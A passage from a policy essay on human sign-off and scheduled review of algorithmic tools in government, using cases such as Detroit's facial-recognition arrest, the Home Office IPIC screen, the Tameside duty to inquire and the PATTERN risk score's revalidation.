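In the line-up, the contractor compared Williams's photograph with the same footage the software had used, so she was likely to make the same mistake, even though the line-up looked like a second, human check. The prosecutor and the magistrate were even further removed from the evidence and depended on what the detective told them.

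Detroit's police chief, James Craig, blamed sloppy investigative work. He had a point, because the detective had a written warning and used a witness who wasn't there. But more senior people had decided to give detectives the software. The city signed a contract worth about $1 million for facial recognition in 2017, and the police used it for around two years before the civilian Board of Police Commissioners approved a policy for it in September 2019. That policy limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, so it would have ruled out a search over stolen watches. Craig said in 2020 that the software, used alone, would misidentify people 95 to 97 per cent of the time. A department that believed this needed strict rules on what detectives could do with a match, but Detroit's had no such rules when the detective received this one.

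Williams sued, and in June 2024, more than four years after his arrest, a settlement paid him $300,000 and changed those rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result, or solely because a witness picked that person from a line-up that followed directly from one. They also need independent and reliable evidence before holding such a line-up. These requirements address what the approvals had missed, because they specify the evidence that must exist before anyone signs. The department also had to train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and audit every case since 2017 in which it had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

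### One click to accept

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases and actions to immigration officials. It draws on information that includes health markers, ethnicity and criminal convictions. The campaign group Privacy International obtained redacted manuals and impact assessments for the tool after a long freedom of information dispute. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that, according to these documents, officials who rejected a recommendation had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons. Officials who accepted one clicked a button and confirmed that other systems were up to date, but did not have to explain their decision.

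The Home Office replied that IPIC is a rules-based workflow tool, not AI that learns from data, and that it helps staff prioritise their work. It also said that an official reviews every recommendation individually. This doesn't answer the objection, because a rules-based tool can also be wrong, and the screen makes disagreeing more work than agreeing whatever kind of tool produced the recommendation. But the documents do not show how often officials accepted bad advice, and a recommendation about which file to open next matters less than one about removing someone from the country.

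An agency that requires staff to give reasons for a rejection can learn where its tool fails, but it learns nothing about why people agreed. Suppose a rent caseworker handles 60 flagged claims in a day, and accepting a score takes ten seconds while rejecting one takes five minutes. The paperwork takes ten minutes if he accepts every score and 68 minutes if he rejects 12. His manager will see only that he has become slow. Polish job counsellors worked under a similar rule.

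The agency could ask for a sentence of reasons whether the official accepts or rejects the score, but staff would probably start pasting in the same sentence. It could instead make both answers a single click, then ask for a full explanation in a random tenth of cases after the official has chosen. An official who had accepted a score without opening the payslips would sometimes have to explain why, and the agency would get comparable reasons for both answers.

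An approval screen also can't control AI that managers don't know about. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in public-sector AI in the UK, with a focus on services for children with special educational needs. Participants said that council staff were secretly using ChatGPT and pasting in sensitive case notes. One said that council traffic showed well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month. *Fault Lines* lists gaps in human accountability as one of the five main challenges for councils.

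A chatbot summarising a social worker's visit might write that a mother has stopped taking her medication when she said she had stopped drinking. The social worker was in the room, so she can catch the error by reading the summary. Her manager was not there and cannot catch it this way, because the false sentence reads as smoothly as the true ones. If the social worker signs without reading, the manager's approval adds a signature without checking whether the summary is accurate. The person who approves an AI summary therefore needs to have been present or to have the original notes or recording, and anyone approving it later needs to know that software wrote it.

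### What the signing official ought to have asked

English administrative law gives courts a way to check how an official reached the decision he signed. In 1976 the House of Lords decided a dispute between the education secretary and Tameside, a council near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives, but a newly elected majority decided to keep them. That meant selecting pupils before the new school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan. The Lords ruled against him. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Lord Diplock asked whether the education secretary had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education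 secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them.

Huq argues that this duty to inquire applies when AI materially influences an official's decision. As well as looking into the claimant's circumstances, the authority should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable for the task and how reliable it is, and it should inquire further the more heavily it relies on the output. In the rent example, suppose an earlier check had found that 30 per cent of "income mismatch" flags came from duplicated wages, but nobody told the caseworkers. If one of them then refuses a claim because of such a flag, the agency has made its decision without information central to it, even though he reviewed the file and signed the letter.

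This argument is valuable because the duty still applies when a human is meaningfully involved, whereas the UK's new safeguards for automated decisions do not. An agency that points to its caseworker to avoid those safeguards would still have to show that it had a sound basis for relying on the score. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly argues in *AI in local decision making* that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

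The standard is lenient, however. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court said that it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate. Judges will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. An agency might meet that test with a supplier's accuracy report that an independent auditor would find seriously flawed. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the test is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because the more an official relies on a tool, the more a rational decision depends on information about it. The courts have some room to be stricter. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent immigration detention case, which did not concern AI but suggests that the home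 secretary sometimes has a heavier duty to inquire than lawyers had thought.

The duty to inquire also places responsibility more sensibly than a signature does, because it falls on the public authority and a court need not decide whether an overworked caseworker was personally careless. If the authority failed to inquire, the court can quash the decision. A ruling that the authority knew too little about its tool could also cast doubt on other decisions made with the same information, so it comes closer than an ordinary appeal to correcting the system. But someone has to bring the case, and a tenant whose refusal letter never mentions a score has no reason to ask what the authority knew about it.

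No caseworker could research a tool's reliability for each claim, so the agency should do this once, when it approves the tool, and give caseworkers the results. A single page could show how often scores above 70 had proved wrong, which faults the agency already knew about, and what information the tool lacked. The head of the agency has the power to refuse the tool, so they would sign the page before launch and be the first person blamed if it turned out to be false.

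### Testing the signature

Time is the easiest condition to check. An agency can multiply the number of approvals by the minutes a proper reading takes, as with the Brazilian offices, and then either hire enough people or require approval for fewer decisions. Nobody has established how many minutes make a difference. Poland's hurried job-centre interviews can't show this, because the counsellors faced many other obstacles to overriding the tool.

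Allegheny County provided a better, though accidental, test of whether access to evidence helps. Call screeners there who could open the original records often made up for scores that were too low. This fits the Detroit arrest, where none of the people who approved the next step had independent evidence of who took the watches.

People who sign off must be free to refuse, since an approval that nobody may withhold only acknowledges receipt. But that freedom isn't enough, as most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm showed. There is even less evidence on the approval of whole tools. Canada's ministers and the council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, can refuse to approve a tool, but nobody has compared the results with those of similar governments that lack this power.

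Requiring equal effort to accept or reject a tool's recommendation would be simple to test, but it is largely untested in the offices where it matters. The Home Office could adapt the trial of easy and laborious overrides proposed earlier by giving a random half of its officials a screen on which accepting and rejecting take the same number of clicks.

Even where conditions for sign-off are good at first, reviewers may become worse at catching errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), the social psychologist Nicolas Spatola reports that people in his experiments relied more on AI over time when it gave them direct answers than when it supported their own deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, that habit left them less able to notice even obvious errors. In other work, he found that human expertise sways decisions more than algorithmic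 expertise does, which is a reason to hide the first approval from the second signatory. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after using a tool for a long time.

An agency could test whether sign-off catches errors by planting some. Over a year, it might slip 50 files with a known mistake into the approval queue and remove them before they affected anyone. If the official who signs stopped 30 of them, her true detection rate would probably lie between about 46 and 74 per cent. If she stopped five, the agency would learn, before a tenant or a journalist did, that her signature was close to worthless as a check. It should then examine her workload and what her screen shows her before judging her performance, because a test used only to find someone to discipline would blame her for failures she may have had little power to prevent.

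## Whether regular scheduled review finds what warnings miss

*Scheduled review* commits an agency to re-examining a tool at fixed intervals, whether or not there has been a warning. The argument for it is that many of the tool's mistakes never lead to a warning.

### Why few complaints prove little

Suppose the payroll fault in the rent example delays 41 tenants' payments in one month. Caseworkers spot 25 of the duplicates and release the money. Ten other tenants get paid after asking the agency to reconsider. Five give up, and one appeals to a tribunal. A manager who counts only tribunal cases will see one mistake in 10,000 claims, although the same rule failed 41 times.

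The tenants who gave up had no reason to suspect the software, because their letter didn't mention a score. The ten who complained were satisfied, and the agency closed their files one by one without comparing them. The caseworkers' corrections are the hardest to see. Karl Hopkins, in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, draws on 17 years in policing, safeguarding and similar work. He points out that once a reviewer has fixed an AI-written summary, the file looks the same as if the summary had been right. The organisation may then be unable to tell a reliable tool from one that staff constantly repair. Good reviewers can therefore weaken the case for their own jobs, because a tool that seems never to fail seems to need little checking.

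*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that capable administrations may be especially good at keeping failures out of sight. The title refers to imperial China, where officials who controlled which documents reached the emperor could govern without taking his throne. Niu thinks digital administration can similarly absorb problems before ministers or the public hear of them.

Niu tested one part of this idea with data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu used the AI Incident Database, a collection of publicly reported AI failures, to identify whether each country had at least one recorded incident in a given year, and a United Nations index of online public services to measure how digital each government was. The analysis compared each country with itself over time, allowed for a general trend, and used the previous year's index score.

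When a country's score rose by 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, its chance of having any recorded incident the next year fell by about 10 percentage points. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A second method gave a significant result, but it could use only six countries because the other four had incidents in every year or in none. The index did not predict how many incidents a country had per person.

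Niu calls the study a "plausibility probe" and accepts that it can't rule out the simpler explanation that highly digital governments are safer. A government would have a clean record whether it prevented failures or hid them. The database also covers private companies, and it isn't obvious how a government's online services could conceal those companies' failures. So the study is weak evidence that digital administration hides failures. Niu's two historical examples are more persuasive on the narrower point that a lack of reported failures is little evidence of safety. Australia and the Netherlands both scored very highly for digital government while Robodebt and the childcare benefits affair were harming people.

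### What a review should examine

A scheduled review has to look in places where nobody has raised an alarm. In the rent agency, it might cover the following.

| What to examine | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Changes in the model, the data or the claimants | A new payroll package, or more claimants with two employers |
| A random sample of decisions, decided again | Errors nobody reported, such as a payment on a forged tenancy agreement |
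| Appeals and their outcomes | Tribunals that keep reversing refusals for the same reason, or groups that hardly ever appeal |
| Overrides, decided again | Whether staff depart from the tool at the right times |
| Staff workload | How many minutes a caseworker really has for each flagged claim |
| Quiet corrections | How often staff repair a record without recording an override |

The tool can change even if the agency does nothing, for instance when a supplier updates the language model behind it. Its users can change too. Two years after managers introduce a score as one piece of evidence, it may be the only thing new caseworkers read.

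Niu also suggests that welfare systems keep a log of which records the software used in each case, which ones it found but left out, and why. A reviewer with a few hundred of these logs could find out whether a tool regularly ignores letters from employers, which no single file would show.

### Recording the near misses

An agency can't count quiet corrections unless someone records them. Hopkins wants public bodies to keep the original source and the AI's first draft with the final version, and to log any substantial correction as a *near miss*, an error that someone stopped before it did harm. He also wants them to measure "correction burden", or how often staff restore missing context, rewrite conclusions or reject a draft.

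Suppose a tool writes 1,000 summaries of home visits in a month, and 160 of them leave out something important. Social workers correct 150 and miss ten, one of which leads to a complaint. A manager who relies on complaints would count one bad summary instead of 160, and might halve the time for checking. Many of the errors that staff used to correct would then stay in the families' records.

An opinion piece on Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes a near miss in an English court. In July 2026 the High Court recorded that submissions for the Crown Prosecution Service in an extradition case had cited two legal authorities that did not exist. The service said generative AI may have been the immediate source, but blamed inadequate checking. The false citations had passed from one document into another and gone unnoticed at an earlier stage of the case. They did not affect the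 outcome. The service apologised and reviewed 78 other cases the same lawyer had handled.

Reviewing those 78 cases could show whether one person had repeated the mistake, but not whether colleagues were working the same way, or whether the next invented case would be caught by a planned check or by a reader who happened to notice it. The Apolitical piece makes this criticism, though it calls the response proportionate. A scheduled review could examine both questions because it doesn't start from one person's error.

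A rise in reported near misses can mean that the tool is getting worse or that staff are reporting more. An agency can find out which by checking a random sample of the tool's original drafts. If the share of drafts with errors is stable while reports go up, staff are reporting more. If managers treat every rise as a failure, staff will soon report less, even though the tool makes just as many errors.

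In November 2024 the Government of Canada proposed that federal departments document complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides, and use these records to find and correct problems. The records would cover a caseworker overriding a score, but probably not one retyping a wage figure before the software calculates the score.

### One override rate, three different offices

Overrides are the easiest part of a reviewer's work to count, but the count can be badly misleading. Each office below handles 10,000 outputs and overrides 100, or 1 per cent.

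| Office | Wrong outputs | Errors that overrides fix | Right outputs that overrides spoil | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, good reviewers | 100 | 90 | 10 | 20 |
| Poor tool, staff afraid to object | 500 | 60 | 40 | 480 |
| Accurate tool, poor reviewers | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |

Staff in the second office rightly doubt 300 of the wrong outputs and mistakenly doubt 200 of the right ones, but they act on only a fifth of their doubts. Reviewers in the third office do more harm than good. A target for overrides would help neither office. The frightened staff in the second could meet it by rejecting outputs in easy cases that nobody will question, and the poor reviewers in the third would make more decisions worse.

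A second official could distinguish the offices by deciding again all 100 overridden cases in each, along with 500 of the 9,900 that staff accepted. She would find about ten bad overrides and probably no more than one missed error in the first office; about 40 bad overrides and 22 missed errors in the second; and about 90 bad overrides and four or five missed errors in the third. She would also need the first official's reasons, so that she could recognise deliberate exceptions.

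### Testing reviewers with known errors

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advises organisations on auditing human review. Its *Human review* page tells them to log what reviewers did and considered when challenging a decision. As an option, it suggests "mystery shopping", in which someone supplies deliberately misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful.

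A test that used only planted errors would reward a caseworker who rejects everything. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI as a signal detection task, in which a person must tell real signs of trouble from everything else on the screen. A fair test therefore also includes outputs that auditors have confirmed as right. Suppose one caseworker rejects 60 per cent of the planted errors and 2 per cent of the right outputs, while another rejects 80 per cent and 20 per cent. The second catches more planted errors, but if 500 of every 10,000 real outputs are wrong, the first would fix 300 wrong outputs and spoil 190 right ones, while the second would fix 400 and spoil 1,900.

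Planted errors can also help to estimate how many real ones get through:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors caught

If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors and find 180 real ones over the same period, there were probably about 300 real errors, of which they missed 120. With only 50 planted files, the total could plausibly be from about 240 to 390. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones. Invented errors tend to be too obvious, which makes the office look safer than it is, so it would be better to copy them from the near-miss log.

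A caseworker who lets a planted error through may have noticed it and kept quiet. As in the trial of private answers proposed earlier, the agency could check by asking her in confidence about several files, including some with no error, before telling her which were tests.

Staff should know that they will be tested, but not when. There is little published evidence on how well reviewers in public agencies perform in such tests, or on whether testing improves their reviewing.

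### How often the rules require a review

Canada's federal rules require departments to review, approve and update a tool's impact assessment on a schedule, and also when its functions or scope change. Departments choose the interval, so reviews four years apart would still be on a schedule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for tools that handle many cases, affect many people, work in fast-changing conditions or have an impact level of III or IV. The Secretariat's 2023 text of the directive also required scheduled monitoring of outcomes. It allowed the Treasury Board to impose consequences for non-compliance, but did not automatically suspend a tool when a review was late.

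The directive itself has a firmer timetable, since the government reviews it every two years. According to the Government of Canada, the fourth review led to the June 2025 amendments, which strengthened testing and monitoring.

US federal agencies must list their AI uses at least once a year. For high-impact tools, they must also update the impact assessment periodically and, where feasible, have people review the tool for harmful effects, including those caused by changes in the software, its data or its setting. The deadline is stricter for exemptions, since a chief AI officer who has waived a safeguard must certify every year that the waiver is still valid.

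Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies review their arrangements much more often, every three or six months. The reviews would cover incidents, near misses, model updates, dependence on suppliers and any increase in what the AI does without an official. Xavier reasons that the most capable general-purpose models change faster than the evidence about their risks. That applies less to a fixed formula like Poland's, though the claimants and the job market still change. Xavier states that the proposal has not been tested empirically.

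An agency also has to decide how soon it will act on what a review finds. The framework of Gaube and colleagues, which came out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, separates the timing of monitoring from the timing of intervention. Monitoring can be continuous, scheduled or conditional on an event, and intervention can be real-time, scheduled or conditional. In the rent agency, a caseworker who overrides a score intervenes in real time, while the data unit might repair faulty rules in a scheduled update every July. If a review in March finds the payroll fault, waiting for July would mean four more months of late rent, so a serious finding should also trigger a pause.

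### An audit that rebuilt a tool

The clearest example of a scheduled audit that changed a tool comes from US federal prisons, which use a statistical score called PATTERN to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* explains that the First Step Act of 2018 requires the department to review, validate and publicly release its risk assessment system "on an annual basis".

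The prison service began using version 1.2 of the tool in January 2020. A year later, expert consultants working on the annual review reported discrepancies in some of the measures behind the score. They worked with the prison service's researchers to correct the problems, according to the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the U.S. Department of Justice. In December 2021 the institute published a report on the coding and specification errors and described a new version, 1.3. According to a later Justice Department review, the discrepancies led to the "reconstruction of the tool", and the department formally adopted version 1.3 in April 2022.

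This corrected the system without a prisoner having to discover that officials had miscalculated his score. It helped that the law set the interval, outside experts had access to the data, and the department had to publish the results. But the consultants audited the score, not the staff who used it, so the case supports regular audits of tools more than regular tests of reviewers. The department also hired the consultants who audited its tool.

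The repair took 15 months from the consultants' report to formal adoption. The next table shows how such a delay could affect the rent agency's tenants, assuming a fault affects 41 of them a month, starts at a random point between reviews and is found at the next review.

| Interval between reviews | Average wait for a review | Tenants affected if repair takes 15 months | Tenants affected if repair takes one month |
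|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6 months | 861 | 287 |
| Six months | 3 months | 738 | 164 |
| Three months | 1.5 months | 677 | 103 |

When repairs are slow, reviewing four times a year instead of once spares about a fifth of the tenants. Keeping the yearly review but repairing faster spares two-thirds. An agency that can fund only one improvement should probably spend the money on faster repairs, or at least on suspending the faulty rule until it is repaired.

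A review held on schedule may still change nothing. In April 2019 Australia's Ombudsman reported good progress on his recommendations while Robodebt was still averaging incomes, and Poland's audit office could criticise profiling but had no power to end it. PATTERN is only one case, and nobody seems to have compared similar tools with and without scheduled reviews, so there is no good estimate of how many errors such reviews prevent or how often their reports go unread.

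### Permission that runs out

After an ordinary review, a tool keeps running unless someone acts on the report. A government could reverse this by making permission to use the tool expire after a year unless an official renews it. Managers who ignored a critical report would then lose the tool, so they would have a reason to repair the payroll rule before the deadline.

The person who renews permission must be able to refuse it and must have no stake in the savings. Niu suggests looking for proof of independence, such as documented occasions when a safety team delayed or blocked a release. A body that has renewed every permission for ten years may have examined only excellent tools, or it may approve tools as a formality, so its renewal rate is as ambiguous as a 1 per cent override rate. It would help to know how many faults agencies repaired to qualify for renewal.

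Renewal could also give caseworkers a say they lacked at adoption. The audit unit would ask them, without going through their managers, which outputs they routinely correct, which faults they have stopped reporting and how long a proper check takes. If three teams described the same unrepaired fault, the renewing official would have to refuse renewal or explain in writing why the teams were wrong. Some caseworkers may exaggerate because they fear for their jobs, so the official should compare their answers with the random sample. This would also suit supporters of institutional oversight, since it uses frontline knowledge to examine the agency's decision to keep the tool.

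Auditing every high-impact US federal use each year would be very expensive. At three months per audit, as in the earlier estimate, it would take about 111 teams. Governments would have to reserve full audits for the tools that could do the most harm and accept a sample, a staff survey and a list of changes for the others. A rushed official with a hundred renewals to sign would also face much the same pressure to approve without checking as a caseworker with a hundred scores to review.

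The agency must also be able to manage without the tool if renewal is refused. By the first renewal date, it may have cut the caseworkers who once checked claims by hand, and officials will not switch off a tool if tenants would go unpaid the next morning. The original permission should therefore require a fallback, such as provisional payments, and enough trained staff to run it. If a review is late for innocent reasons, the permission could be extended briefly, but only once, because repeated extensions would make the deadline meaningless.

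It is unknown whether agencies would repair more faults if their permission to use a tool expired unless renewed. A government that introduced this rule for many tools at once could test it by randomly assigning some tools a first renewal date after six months and others after 18. If known faults were repaired sooner in the tools with early dates, the deadline would be the likely reason. If agencies in both groups left the faults alone and still got their renewals, the rule would have added another approval step without getting the tools repaired.
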